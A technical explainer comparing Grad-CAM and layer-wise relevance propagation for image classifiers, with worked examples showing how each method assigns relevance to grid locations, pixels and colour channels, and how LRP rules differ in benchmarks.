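# Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation: what each assigns to image locations and colour channels

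## What does an attribution map of an image contain?

A convolutional neural network that classifies images takes in a photograph and returns one number for each class it has learned, such as "tabby cat" or "espresso". The output doesn't show which part of the photograph led to those numbers. Attribution methods try to show this by giving every pixel, or every patch of pixels, a number for how much it contributed to the result for one image and one class. People usually view these numbers as colours laid over the photograph. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, lists many names for the resulting picture, including sensitivity map, saliency map and pixel attribution map.

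Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), a group based mostly in Berlin, introduced one such method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in July 2015. Their paper, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, aimed to split a classifier's output into contributions from single pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), from Virginia Tech and the Georgia Institute of Technology, released *Grad-CAM* (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) as a preprint in October 2016 and formally published it in 2017. They wanted a map that marks the cat for the class "cat" and the dog for the class "dog" when both are in the picture, and a method that works for almost any convolutional network without retraining.

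Grad-CAM gives one value for each location on a coarse grid, with no separate values for colour channels. LRP gives one value for each colour channel of each pixel.

### From pixels to a class score

The network receives a colour photograph as an array of height × width × 3 numbers, which give the red, green and blue intensities of each pixel. VGG-16, a 2014 network that appears in much of this literature, takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so its input contains 150,528 numbers.

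A convolutional layer turns this block into another block. It does so with kernels, which are small grids of weights, often 3 × 3, with a separate set of weights for each incoming channel. At each location the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath them, adds up the products over the whole window and over all incoming channels, and adds a constant called the bias. In symbols, adapted from Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*:

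A(o, i, j) = u(o) + Σ_c Σ_a Σ_b K(o, c, a, b) · X(c, i + a, j + b)

Here X is the incoming block and A the outgoing one, c and o index the incoming and outgoing channels, (i, j) is the location, (a, b) is the offset inside the window, K is the weights and u is the bias. The layer applies the same weights at every location, so each of its many kernels produces one map of responses, with high values where the patch matches the kernel's pattern. A 3 × 3 layer that turns three colour channels into 64 maps needs 9 · 3 · 64 + 64 = 1,792 parameters, whatever the size of the photograph.

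After a convolution, the network typically applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero. At some points it also shrinks the grid, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Each cell in a later layer depends on a larger area of the image. In VGG-16, the grid shrinks from 224 × 224 to 14 × 14 by the final convolutional layer. Fully connected layers then turn the last maps into one number per class. Every output of these layers depends on every input, and the outputs are no longer arranged in a grid.

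That number is the class score. The softmax then converts the scores of all classes into probabilities that add up to 1, but both methods normally explain the score rather than the probability. This is sensible because the probability of "cat" can rise merely because the score for "dog" has fallen.

Both methods also need a way to describe how the class score depends on the values that feed into it. The standard tool is the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when one value changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. If raising a pixel's red value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.05, the gradient there is 5. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every value in every layer.

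An input's gradient is different from its contribution to the score. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, illustrates this with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a bias. The gradient for each input is its weight, which is the same for every image. The contribution is the weight times the input's value. If the weight is 5 and the red value is 0.8, the gradient is 5 and the contribution is 4. If the red value is 0, the gradient is still 5 but the contribution is 0. This product is called gradient × input, and in a linear model the products add up exactly to the score minus the bias. Deep networks aren't linear, and much of the disagreement about attribution methods concerns what should replace the product in those networks.

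### Two kinds of channel

The word "channel" has two meanings in the account above, and mixing them up makes the rest of the subject confusing.

A channel of the input image is its red, green or blue layer, while a channel inside the network is one of the activation maps that a convolutional layer produces. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with AlexNet, an early network for photographs. AlexNet's first layer has 96 kernels of 11 × 11 positions, each with one set of weights per colour, so one can print the kernels as small colour pictures and see what they match. This doesn't work for deeper layers, because their input channels no longer stand for colours.

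This is because the convolution formula sums over c, so the first layer already merges red, green and blue into each number it outputs. One of its 64 maps may respond to a colour contrast and another to an oriented edge, but none is a red map that a later layer could pass on. "Adding over the channels" therefore merges three colours at the image, but dozens or hundreds of learned patterns in a hidden layer. From here on, "colour channel" means a layer of the input image, and "feature channel" means an activation map.

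### The attribution block and its two totals

A method that carries attribution back to the input image returns an array with the same shape as the image, where R(c, i, j) is the attribution of colour channel c at row i and column j. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) compares ten methods using relevance values in this form. The flat heatmaps shown in papers come from combining the three channel values at each pixel into one.

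Papers are inconsistent about which of the two objects they call a heatmap. Samek and colleagues use the word for all the values, one per input, while Arras and colleagues use it both before and after combining the colour channels. From here on, "heatmap" means a map with exactly one value per location.

One can add up the block in two directions:

M(i, j) = Σ_c R(c, i, j)

T(c) = Σ_i Σ_j R(c, i, j)

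The first total, M, is a heatmap used for localisation, which means finding where in the image the evidence lies. The second, T, has one number per colour channel and no positions. It is used for channel attribution, which means finding which colour channel carried the evidence.

A very small case makes this concrete. Take an image of 2 × 2 pixels and a linear classifier without a bias that gives it a class score of 8. The twelve products of weight and pixel value might be these:

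| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total per colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Green | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Blue | −1 | −3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Total per location | 5 | 0 | −2 | 5 | 8 |

The bottom row is the heatmap and the last column is the channel attribution. Both add up to the class score of 8 because they sum the same twelve numbers, one by pixel and the other by channel. In the heatmap, the top left and bottom right pixels are both 5, although the first value comes mainly from red and the second from blue. The channel attribution also loses detail, since blue has the smallest total of the three colours but the largest single entry in the table.

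Even together, the two sets of totals don't determine the individual values in the block. Adding 1 to red at the top left and subtracting 1 from red at the bottom right, while doing the opposite with green, leaves every total in the table unchanged. So knowing which colour mattered at which place requires keeping all twelve values.

Most studies use only the first total. Arras and colleagues say they are interested in the location of the relevance and not its colour, and location is all they need to score a map against the known outlines of objects. Plain addition is one of several ways to merge the three colour values (they tried ten), and it is common with LRP. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), for example, treats the sum over the colour channels as the total relevance of a pixel.

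Readers can easily overlook what a heatmap leaves open, because the photograph lies underneath it. Bach and colleagues show LRP heatmaps for a network trained on a thousand classes of photographs. For an espresso cup, the rim and handle received high values and the sweets next to the cup very little. Bach and colleagues attribute the sweets' small contribution to their grey colour, which is wrong for an espresso. They may well be right, but the heatmap shows only that the sweets contributed little, and the explanation by colour comes from a person looking at the photograph.

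### How many numbers each method returns

For VGG-16, LRP returns far more numbers than Grad-CAM. LRP redistributes the class score backwards, layer by layer, until each of the 150,528 input values has a share. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature channels of the final convolutional layer and adds the weighted maps together, which gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 numbers. LRP returns 768 numbers for each one in this grid, because each grid cell corresponds to 256 pixels and each pixel has three colour channels.

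Selvaraju and colleagues chose the final convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between high-level content, such as the parts of an object, and spatial detail, which the later fully connected layers lose. At this layer, Grad-CAM can't separate the contributions of the colour channels. It sums over feature channels, and the network combined the colours many layers earlier, so no processing of the map's 196 numbers can recover a separate value for each colour.

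The term "pixel-wise" in the title of Bach and colleagues' paper can be misleading, because their definition splits the score into one term per input dimension. The handwritten digits in their experiments are grey images of 28 × 28 pixels, so each pixel gets one term, for 784 in all. A colour photograph has three input dimensions at every pixel, so each pixel gets three terms, which must be merged to give a single value.

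### Signed maps and positive-only maps

Bach and colleagues define attributions so that a positive value is evidence for the class and a negative value is evidence against it. Their handwritten digits show why having both signs can be useful. When they explain the score for "4" on an image of a "4" that is open at the top, the blank gap receives strong positive relevance. When they explain the score for "9" on the same image, the gap receives negative relevance, because a 9 would have a stroke there to close the loop.

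Grad-CAM's last step is a ReLU, which sets every negative value in the map to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative locations probably belong to other classes in the image, and they report that without this step the maps sometimes highlight more than the desired class and localise it less well. Dropping negative values is reasonable for finding an object, but it makes zeros ambiguous. Applying the same step to the heatmap from the 2 × 2 example turns 5, 0, −2, 5 into 5, 0, 0, 5. The bottom left pixel, which counted against the class, now looks the same as the top right one, where green and blue cancelled out, and the map no longer adds up to the class score.

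A map from LRP isn't always signed either. For a new network with ReLUs, Samek and colleagues recommend first trying a setting that follows only positive contributions and returns only positive relevance. Even when the values are signed, authors often take absolute values before drawing the picture, as the same chapter does for its overlays, so a published image may omit the signs of the underlying values.

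### Enlarging a coarse map

A 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map must be enlarged to overlay a 224 × 224 photograph, usually by bilinear interpolation. The grid values sit 16 pixels apart, and each pixel between them receives a weighted average of the four surrounding values, with nearer values weighted more. If a pixel lies a fraction s of the way across and t of the way down between these values, the weights are (1 − s)(1 − t) for the top left value, s(1 − t) for the top right, (1 − s)t for the bottom left and st for the bottom right. For example, if the top values are 8 and 0 from left to right and the bottom values are 4 and 0, a pixel a quarter of the way across and halfway down receives 0.375 · 8 + 0.375 · 4 = 4.5.

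The result has 50,176 values and looks smooth, but all of them are computed from the original 196. A single non-zero cell becomes a soft blob about 32 pixels wide, and its outline reflects the spacing of the grid rather than any edge in the photograph. Laying the grid over the image also assumes that a cell's value belongs to the patch directly beneath it, although each cell in a deep layer depends on a much wider area.

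Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge the limit using a photograph that the network labels "tiger cat". Their map clearly locates the cat but is too coarse to show why the network chose that particular kind of cat. To recover the detail, they enlarge the map and multiply it, pixel by pixel, with a finer map from a second method that works at the level of the image. The combined map shows the cat's stripes.

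## How does Grad-CAM decide which places matter?

Grad-CAM extends an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks of one particular build. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, started from networks that have almost nothing between the final convolutional layer and the class scores. Such a network averages each feature map over all its locations, a step called global average pooling, and then computes each class score as a weighted sum of these averages. Write A_k(i, j) for the activation of feature channel k at location (i, j), Z for the number of locations and w_k for the weight that connects channel k to the class. Leaving out the bias, the class score is

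Y = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j A_k(i, j)

These are plain sums, so one can add over the feature channels first and over the locations afterwards:

Y = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j [ Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j) ]

The part in square brackets is the CAM heatmap, which has one value per location. Its average over the grid is the class score. (Zhou and colleagues sum the activations instead of averaging them, so their map sums to the score. The two versions differ only by the constant Z.) CAM involves no approximation at this layer, because it only reorders a sum that the network already computes.

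But most networks of the time didn't have this form. VGG-16 has fully connected layers after its last feature maps, so it has no w_k. Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers with a new convolutional layer followed by average pooling, then retrain the network. The altered network misclassified 33.4% of photographs from ImageNet, the standard thousand-class collection, compared with 31.2% for the original. The resulting map also explains the altered network rather than the original one.

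### Gradients in place of weights

Selvaraju and colleagues get their weights from gradients, which any of these networks can supply without retraining. One runs the image through the network, picks a class, and computes the gradient of its score backwards, stopping at the final convolutional layer. For VGG-16, which has 512 feature channels there, this gives 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 gradients. Averaging them over the locations leaves one weight per feature channel:

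α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂Y/∂A_k(i, j)

The heatmap is then the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j) )

The weight α_k measures how much the class score would change, on average, if channel k rose slightly at one location. In effect the method replaces everything after the final convolutional layer with a weighted sum whose weights hold only near this one image. Arras and colleagues describe it as a variation of gradient × input, moved to the last convolutional layer and with the gradient averaged over locations first. (That averaging can do harm, and a later variant called HiResCAM leaves it out.)

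In a CAM network, the gradient for channel k is w_k/Z at every location, so its average, α_k, is also w_k/Z. Grad-CAM therefore returns the CAM map, apart from the constant and the zeroing. In VGG-16, the gradient varies between locations, and its average may not summarise it well. Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, adds that gradients can fade towards zero, and that the feature map with the largest weight isn't always the one that raises the network's confidence most. Score-CAM, one of the successors in Pham's overview, gets its weights from extra forward passes instead of gradients. It still adds up weighted feature maps, so it also returns one value per location.

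Users enlarge the map and usually rescale it to run from 0 to 1 before displaying it, as Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari describe in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). Rescaling makes the constant Z irrelevant, but it also hides how strong the evidence was, because a map that peaks at 0.01 looks as vivid as one that peaks at 10. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 assigned a probability above 0.9999 to "airliner" and about 10⁻²⁰ to "boxer", the dog's breed. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog, which they interpret as robustness to adversarial noise. The result also shows that a clear heatmap for a class is no sign that the network favoured that class.

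### The same steps on a 2 × 2 grid

Suppose the final convolutional layer has only two feature channels and four locations. Writing each map row by row, let

A₁ = [[2, 0], [0, 2]] and A₂ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

and let the class score be 2 · mean(A₁) − mean(A₂). The means are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 1.5.

Each cell makes up a quarter of its map's mean. Raising any cell of A₁ by one unit therefore raises the score by 2/4 = 0.5, and raising any cell of A₂ lowers it by 0.25. The gradients are the same at all four locations, so averaging changes nothing, and the weights are α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = −0.25. The signed map is

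0.5 · A₁ − 0.25 · A₂ = [[1, −0.25], [−0.25, 1]]

The signed map's four values add up to 1.5, the class score. Setting the negatives to zero gives [[1, 0], [0, 1]], which adds up to 2. This is 0.5 more than the score because it leaves out the evidence against the class. The signed map adds up to the score here because the network has a simple ending, but it needn't do so in a network with several fully connected layers between the map and the score.

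### Why the map has no colours

Each value in the map is a sum over feature channels. In the example, the top left value is 0.5 · 2 + (−0.25) · 0 = 1, and in VGG-16 each of the 196 values is a sum of 512 such products. Captum, a software library of attribution methods, has an option that turns this sum off and returns all 512 products at every location. Each product belongs to a feature channel, not to one of the image's colour channels.

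The red, green and blue channels are no longer separate in the deep layers that Grad-CAM uses, because the first layer has already merged them. A first-layer output of 0.8 might come from 0.8 of red, or from 0.3 of red and 0.5 of green, and the later layers receive the same 0.8 either way. A deep feature channel may respond mostly to red things, but its activation is still a single number with no red, green and blue parts.

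Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network that answers questions about photographs. The method needs only an output with a gradient, so they could use the score of an answer. They asked for the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for "red" marked the lower, red part, the map for "yellow" marked the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" marked the whole hydrant. The maps are persuasive as localisation, but the viewer gets the colours from the photograph rather than from the maps. The map for "yellow" would look the same if the network had recognised the cap by its shape and learned that caps are usually yellow.

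### What the zeroing removes

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep other objects out of the map. To test it, they drew a box around the strongest region of each map and compared the box with the labelled object. Removing the ReLU raised the share of images with a wrong class or a badly placed box from 59.65% to 74.98%.

I̲t would be easy to read too much into that gap.

The box rule keeps only values above 15% of the map's maximum, which already excludes negative values, so much of the difference probably comes from how Selvaraju and colleagues rescaled the signed map beforehand. Taking the absolute value of every gradient, which removes the distinction between evidence for and against a class, lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%. They note that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so distinguishing between classes does little to improve a map's score on this test.

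To recover the negative evidence, Selvaraju and colleagues flip the sign of the gradients and repeat the same steps. The resulting map marks the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. In the 2 × 2 example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the new map is [[0, 0.25], [0.25, 0]]. Captum applies the ReLU only if the user asks for it, so its default output is the signed map. Maps reported as "Grad-CAM" may therefore differ in whether they include negative values.

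Sometimes the ReLU sets the whole map to zero. Suppose the two feature maps are the same as in the example, but the score is 4 − 2 · mean(A₁) − mean(A₂), where 4 is a bias. The score is again 1.5, but the weights are now −0.5 and −0.25, and the signed map is [[−1, −0.25], [−0.25, −1]], which the ReLU turns blank. The score is positive only because of the bias, which has no location. A blank map therefore means that the weighted sum was nowhere positive, and the image may still have affected the score a great deal. Arras and colleagues got some blank maps in their comparison and excluded them, so their averages for Grad-CAM cover only the cases where the map was not blank.

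### Grid size and the choice of layer

On a 224-pixel image, a cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels, four times the area of a cell in a 14 × 14 grid. Zhou and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, a 2014 network that ends in a 7 × 7 grid, with a version they had cut short at 14 × 14. The shortened network made more errors in naming the object (35.0% against 31.9%) but fewer in locating it (56.40% against 60.09%). They attributed the better locating to the finer grid, which is plausible, although the shortened network also had a new layer and extra training.

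Even a 14 × 14 grid is too coarse for some objects. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as rough starting points for training a second network to outline objects. In one photograph, that network missed the bicycles, whose frames are far thinner than a grid cell. In another, it outlined two people's faces but not their clothes. A finer grid probably wouldn't have helped there, since the classifier may have relied on just the faces.

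Earlier layers have finer grids (VGG-16 has one of 28 × 28 just before its last block of layers), but when Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps there for "tiger cat" on VGG-16 and AlexNet, the maps got steadily worse towards the early layers. The evidence is pictures rather than measurements, but the explanation is convincing. Early feature channels depend on small patches and respond to local patterns such as edges. A channel for vertical edges is active on the cat's stripes, but also on the dog and the door frame, and Grad-CAM gives it a single weight for the whole image. A late channel that responds to something like a cat's ear is active mostly where the ear is, so using a single weight is much less of a problem.

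### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Grad-CAM, which brought out the tiger cat's stripes, multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a finer map computed at the pixels. The finer map comes from guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to show which parts of an image activate a given unit.

Guided backpropagation differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient wherever the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative gradients arriving from the layer above. For example, if three ReLUs have forward inputs 3, −1 and 2 and receive gradients −2, 4 and 5, ordinary backpropagation passes back −2, 0 and 5, while guided backpropagation passes back 0, 0 and 5. Blocking negative gradients removes influences that would lower the score and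 gives much cleaner pictures, but Springenberg and colleagues say the result is no longer a true gradient.

The backward pass goes all the way to the image, so it returns a value B(c, i, j) for each colour channel c of each pixel. With U for the enlarged Grad-CAM map, the combination is

G(c, i, j) = U(i, j) · B(c, i, j)

U has no index for colour. If U is 0.5 at some pixel and the guided values for red, green and blue are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.3, −0.1 and 0.05. Grad-CAM has halved all three and left their proportions alone. Where U is zero, all three values disappear. (The version in Captum's *Guided GradCAM* also uses the non-negative map here, even though the library's plain Grad-CAM keeps negative values by default.)

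Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, and Grad-CAM contributes the choice of object. Guided backpropagation alone gives nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog". Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which object each map depicted. The workers were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, no better than guessing, and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. Arras and colleagues measured how much of each map's attribution lay inside the right object, and they think the combined method does well mainly because of guided backpropagation. Both can be true, because the workers only had to identify the object, whereas the

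second test also gives lower scores to maps that spill over the object's edges.

The colours in a Guided Grad-CAM picture come entirely from guided backpropagation. They are modified gradients scaled by Grad-CAM's colourless map, and they don't divide the class score among red, green and blue.

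## How does layer-wise relevance propagation reach single pixels and colours?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among red, green and blue. At each layer on the way back to the pixels, it uses both the weights and the activations from the forward pass. In the earlier example, a first-layer output of 0.8 came from 0.3 of red and 0.5 of green. LRP can recompute these two contributions from the image and the weights. If it has assigned that output a relevance of 1.6, a proportional split gives 0.6 to red and 1.0 to green.

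### The backward pass

The pass starts at the output layer, where Samek and colleagues set the relevance of one class to its score before the softmax and the relevance of every other class to zero. The chosen class is usually the one the network predicted, but the correct class can be more useful when the prediction is wrong.

LRP then moves down one layer at a time. Each single value in a layer's output is a neuron. Write a_j for the activation of input j, w_jk for the weight from that input to neuron k, and b_k for the neuron's bias. The input contributes a_j · w_jk, and the neuron's value before the ReLU is

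z_k = b_k + Σ_j a_j · w_jk

In the simplest version, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j · w_jk / z_k) · R_k

The formula sums over k because one input usually feeds many neurons and receives a share of the relevance from each. In VGG-16, the red value of a pixel away from the border feeds 576 first-layer outputs (9 window positions times 64 kernels). Each output has 27 inputs, from nine pixels with three colours each. Every input has its own product of weight and value, so a pixel's red, green and blue values can receive different amounts of relevance. In practice, the step to the pixels often uses a separate rule, since pixel values needn't behave like the non-negative activations inside the network.

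Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. At max pooling, the input with the largest value receives all the relevance. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the formula above applies to it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation takes about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass, and Samek and colleagues mention implementations that compute hundreds of maps per second. But someone has to supply a suitable rule for every type of layer, whereas Grad-CAM needs only gradients.

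### What conservation guarantees

Suppose a neuron has two inputs with activations 2 and 1 and weights 1 and −0.5, and no bias. The contributions are 2 and −0.5, so the neuron's value is 1.5. If its relevance is also 1.5, the inputs receive 2 and −0.5, which again add up to 1.5. Since the same holds for every neuron, the total stays the same from layer to layer:

class score = Σ R in the last hidden layer = … = Σ R at the pixels

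This is conservation, and it is what lets one read the values at the pixels as parts of the class score.

Biases break the equality between the sum of the input relevances and the score. If the neuron has a bias of 0.5, its value and relevance become 2. The inputs still receive 2 and −0.5, and the remaining 0.5 goes to the bias, which belongs to no pixel. With a bias of −0.5, the neuron's value and relevance are 1, but the inputs still receive 1.5 in total, so the map adds up to more than the score. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the input relevances add up exactly to the score only if all biases are zero. They suggest setting the biases to zero to check that one's code is correct.

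Conservation is a weak check on an explanation. For the neuron without a bias, the splits (2, −0.5), (1.5, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and even the absurd (101.5, −100) all conserve relevance, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

### Four rules for the hidden layers

The main rules differ in how they treat negative contributions. In the formulas below, a superscript plus means that negative values are replaced with zero. The sum over l includes all inputs of neuron k, including the bias, which counts as an input with activation 1.

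LRP-0: R_j = Σ_k [ a_j w_jk / Σ_l a_l w_lk ] · R_k

LRP-ε: R_j = Σ_k [ a_j w_jk / (ε + Σ_l a_l w_lk) ] · R_k

LRP-γ: R_j = Σ_k [ a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk⁺) / Σ_l a_l (w_lk + γ w_lk⁺) ] · R_k

z⁺: R_j = Σ_k [ (a_j w_jk)⁺ / Σ_l (a_l w_lk)⁺ ] · R_k

For the neuron with activations (2, 1), weights (1, −0.5) and relevance 1.5, they give:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
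| LRP-ε with ε = 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.375 | 1.125 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | 1.714 | −0.214 | 1.5 |
| z⁺ | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

LRP-0 is the proportional split described earlier, and it keeps negative contributions at full size. When large contributions nearly cancel, it assigns excessively large relevances. If the two contributions were 2 and −1.9, the neuron's value would be only 0.1, and a relevance of 1.5 would be split into 30 and −28.5.

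LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum, so that the denominator can't get close to zero. With ε = 0.5, the 30 and −28.5 shrink to 5 and −4.75. They now add up to 0.25, so the stabiliser has absorbed 1.25 of the 1.5. Samek and colleagues count this loss as an advantage, because it mostly affects neurons whose inputs were weak or contradictory. (In practice ε is usually far smaller than 0.5.)

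LRP-γ multiplies the positive contributions by 1 + γ, leaves the negative ones unchanged, and then rescales both. With γ = 0 it is LRP-0. As γ grows, the negative shares shrink, and with γ = 100 the shares in the example are about 1.504 and −0.004.

The z⁺ rule is the end point of that process, where negative contributions receive no relevance. It is also called α1β0 because it is the αβ rule from Bach and colleagues' original paper with α = 1 and β = 0. The αβ rule divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 gives 3 and −1.5 in the example. The second input would get −1.5 even if it had contributed only −0.001, because the rule fixes the negative total and there is no other negative input to share it. So a strongly negative region in an α2β1 map doesn't necessarily indicate strong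 evidence against the class.

The z⁺ rule can mislead when applied at the output, because a class the network rejects often has a negative score. Suppose two inputs contribute 2 and −3.5 to such a class, giving a score of −1.5. LRP-0 assigns them 2 and −3.5. The z⁺ rule assigns all of the −1.5 to the first input, even though that input supported the class. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) warn in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that this can reverse every sign in the map.

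### Contributions compared with what?

These formulas look like tricks for keeping the numbers under control, and historically some of them probably were. But most also have a derivation, called deep Taylor decomposition, which Samek and colleagues set out. It compares the actual inputs of a neuron with a reference point, meaning some other set of activations for the same inputs. An input's share is then the difference between its actual and reference activation, times its weight, times a constant c_k:

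share of input j = (a_j − ã_j) · w_jk · c_k

In the example the constant is 1, because the neuron's relevance equals its activation. LRP-0 corresponds to the reference point (0, 0), where both inputs are zero. LRP-ε with ε = 0.5 corresponds to (0.5, 0.25), where the neuron still has a value of 0.375, which equals the relevance lost in the table. The reference point is about (0.286, 0.571) for LRP-γ with γ = 1, and (0.5, 1) for z⁺.

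The z⁺ case is the easiest to interpret. At its reference point, the harmful input is unchanged and the helpful input is reduced just enough to bring the neuron's value to zero. The harmful input affects the neuron's value, but it gets no relevance because it is the same at the reference point as in the actual input.

Samek and colleagues use this to explain why LRP-0 gives noisy maps in deep networks: its reference point, with everything switched off, is far from the activations that real images produce. This favours nearer reference points, but it doesn't single out one rule. The α2β1 rule has no derivation of this kind, and it did well in the tests described next.

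### Different rules at different depths

Early work on LRP applied a single rule to the whole network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show the problems with this by running a photograph of a cat and a Bernese mountain dog through VGG-16. Using LRP-0 in every layer gave a speckled map. In a ReLU network, this is the same as gradient × input, and in deep networks gradients vary erratically between nearby inputs, an effect known as gradient shattering. Using the z⁺ rule in every layer gave clean maps, but the maps for the cat and the dog were nearly the same. The rule assigns relevance to whatever activated the neurons along the way, and much of that is the same for both animals.

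A composite configuration uses LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the fully connected layers at the top and z⁺ or α2β1 in the convolutional layers below. There are few top layers, so little noise builds up there, and keeping the negative contributions helps to separate classes. Samek and colleagues consider it hard to identify the positive or negative effect of each pixel through the many convolutional layers. They think it more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels, which z⁺ and α2β1 do by favouring positive contributions.

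Another option for the lower layers is the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, ignoring weights and activations. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied it to all convolutional and pooling layers of VGG-16, they got a coarse blob over the animal that looked much like a CAM map, except that it could contain negative values. Such a map still has a value for every colour of every pixel, so the number of values LRP returns doesn't indicate how much detail they contain.

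To find out whether composites are better by more than eye, Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared maps with the labelled boxes around objects. They used VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, and CaffeNet, a shallower network, on about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection in which one photograph often shows several kinds of object. For each map they computed the share of positive relevance that fell inside the box:

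µ = positive relevance inside the box / positive relevance in the whole image

A high share is easier to reach when the object is large, so a second, weighted score, µ_w, multiplies the share, µ, by the area of the image divided by the area of the box. A map with the same value everywhere has a µ_w of 1.

The test assumes that the networks rely on the objects. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the box or everything outside it with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background, especially for small objects, so the assumption seems reasonable on average, though it may not hold for every image.

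| Method | VOC, µ_w | VOC, µ | ImageNet, µ_w | ImageNet, µ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with α2β1, flat rule at the pixels | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite with z⁺ | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| z⁺ in every layer | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Same value everywhere | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

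The composites clearly score best on VOC, where switching from z⁺ in every layer to a composite that uses z⁺ only in the convolutions raised the weighted score from 1.486 to 2.664. One would expect a large gain here because a map that marks every object in the picture scores badly when only one of them counts.

The ImageNet results are less clear than Kohlbrenner and colleagues suggest. The composite with z⁺ had a slightly lower unweighted share (0.690) than z⁺ in every layer (0.699) and guided backpropagation (0.710), and it came out ahead only after the weighting for small objects. Their conclusion that using a composite matters more than tuning the parameters of its rules holds on VOC. On ImageNet, however, going from z⁺ in every layer to the composite with z⁺ raised the weighted score by about 0.10, while switching the composite from z⁺ to α2β1, with the flat rule at the pixels in both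 cases, raised it by about 0.20.

µ counts only positive relevance, so a map's µ does not rise when its negative relevance is in the right place. Keeping the sign of relevance is one of the main reasons to use LRP-0 or LRP-ε near the output, and this test measures that benefit only indirectly.

### How large should γ be?

Using LRP-γ for the convolutional layers requires choosing a value for γ. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) calculates how far relevance values can spread under different rules. Under z⁺, a starting relevance of 1 never produces a total above 1. Under α2β1, the bound on the sum of the positive values is 2 after one layer, 8 after two and 32 after three, with negative values to offset them. These are worst cases, but they show that the values in a map can become very large even when their total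 is conserved.

With LRP-γ the danger is a denominator near zero. Take a neuron whose positive contributions add up to 1 and whose negative ones add up to −11. Without a bias, a ReLU would switch this neuron off, but many newer networks use smoother functions that let some negative values through. Under LRP-γ the denominator is (1 + γ) · 1 − 11, which is zero at γ = 10. At γ = 12 it is 2, and a relevance of 1 splits into 6.5 and −5.5. At γ = 1000 the shares are about 1.01 and −0.01. Binder and colleagues can bound the values only if, for every neuron with some positive contribution,

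(sum of negative contributions, without the sign) / √γ < sum of positive contributions

In this example, γ would have to exceed 121.

Binder and colleagues presented *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. The supplement to the conference version adds tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-V2-S, and a transformer, Swin-V2-Tiny. In a test that alters the most relevant pixels first, maps became less faithful to the network when γ was too small or β too large. For a photograph of a tricycle, the supplement gives γ = 10 as an example of a value too low for the transformer and γ = 1000 as an appropriate one.

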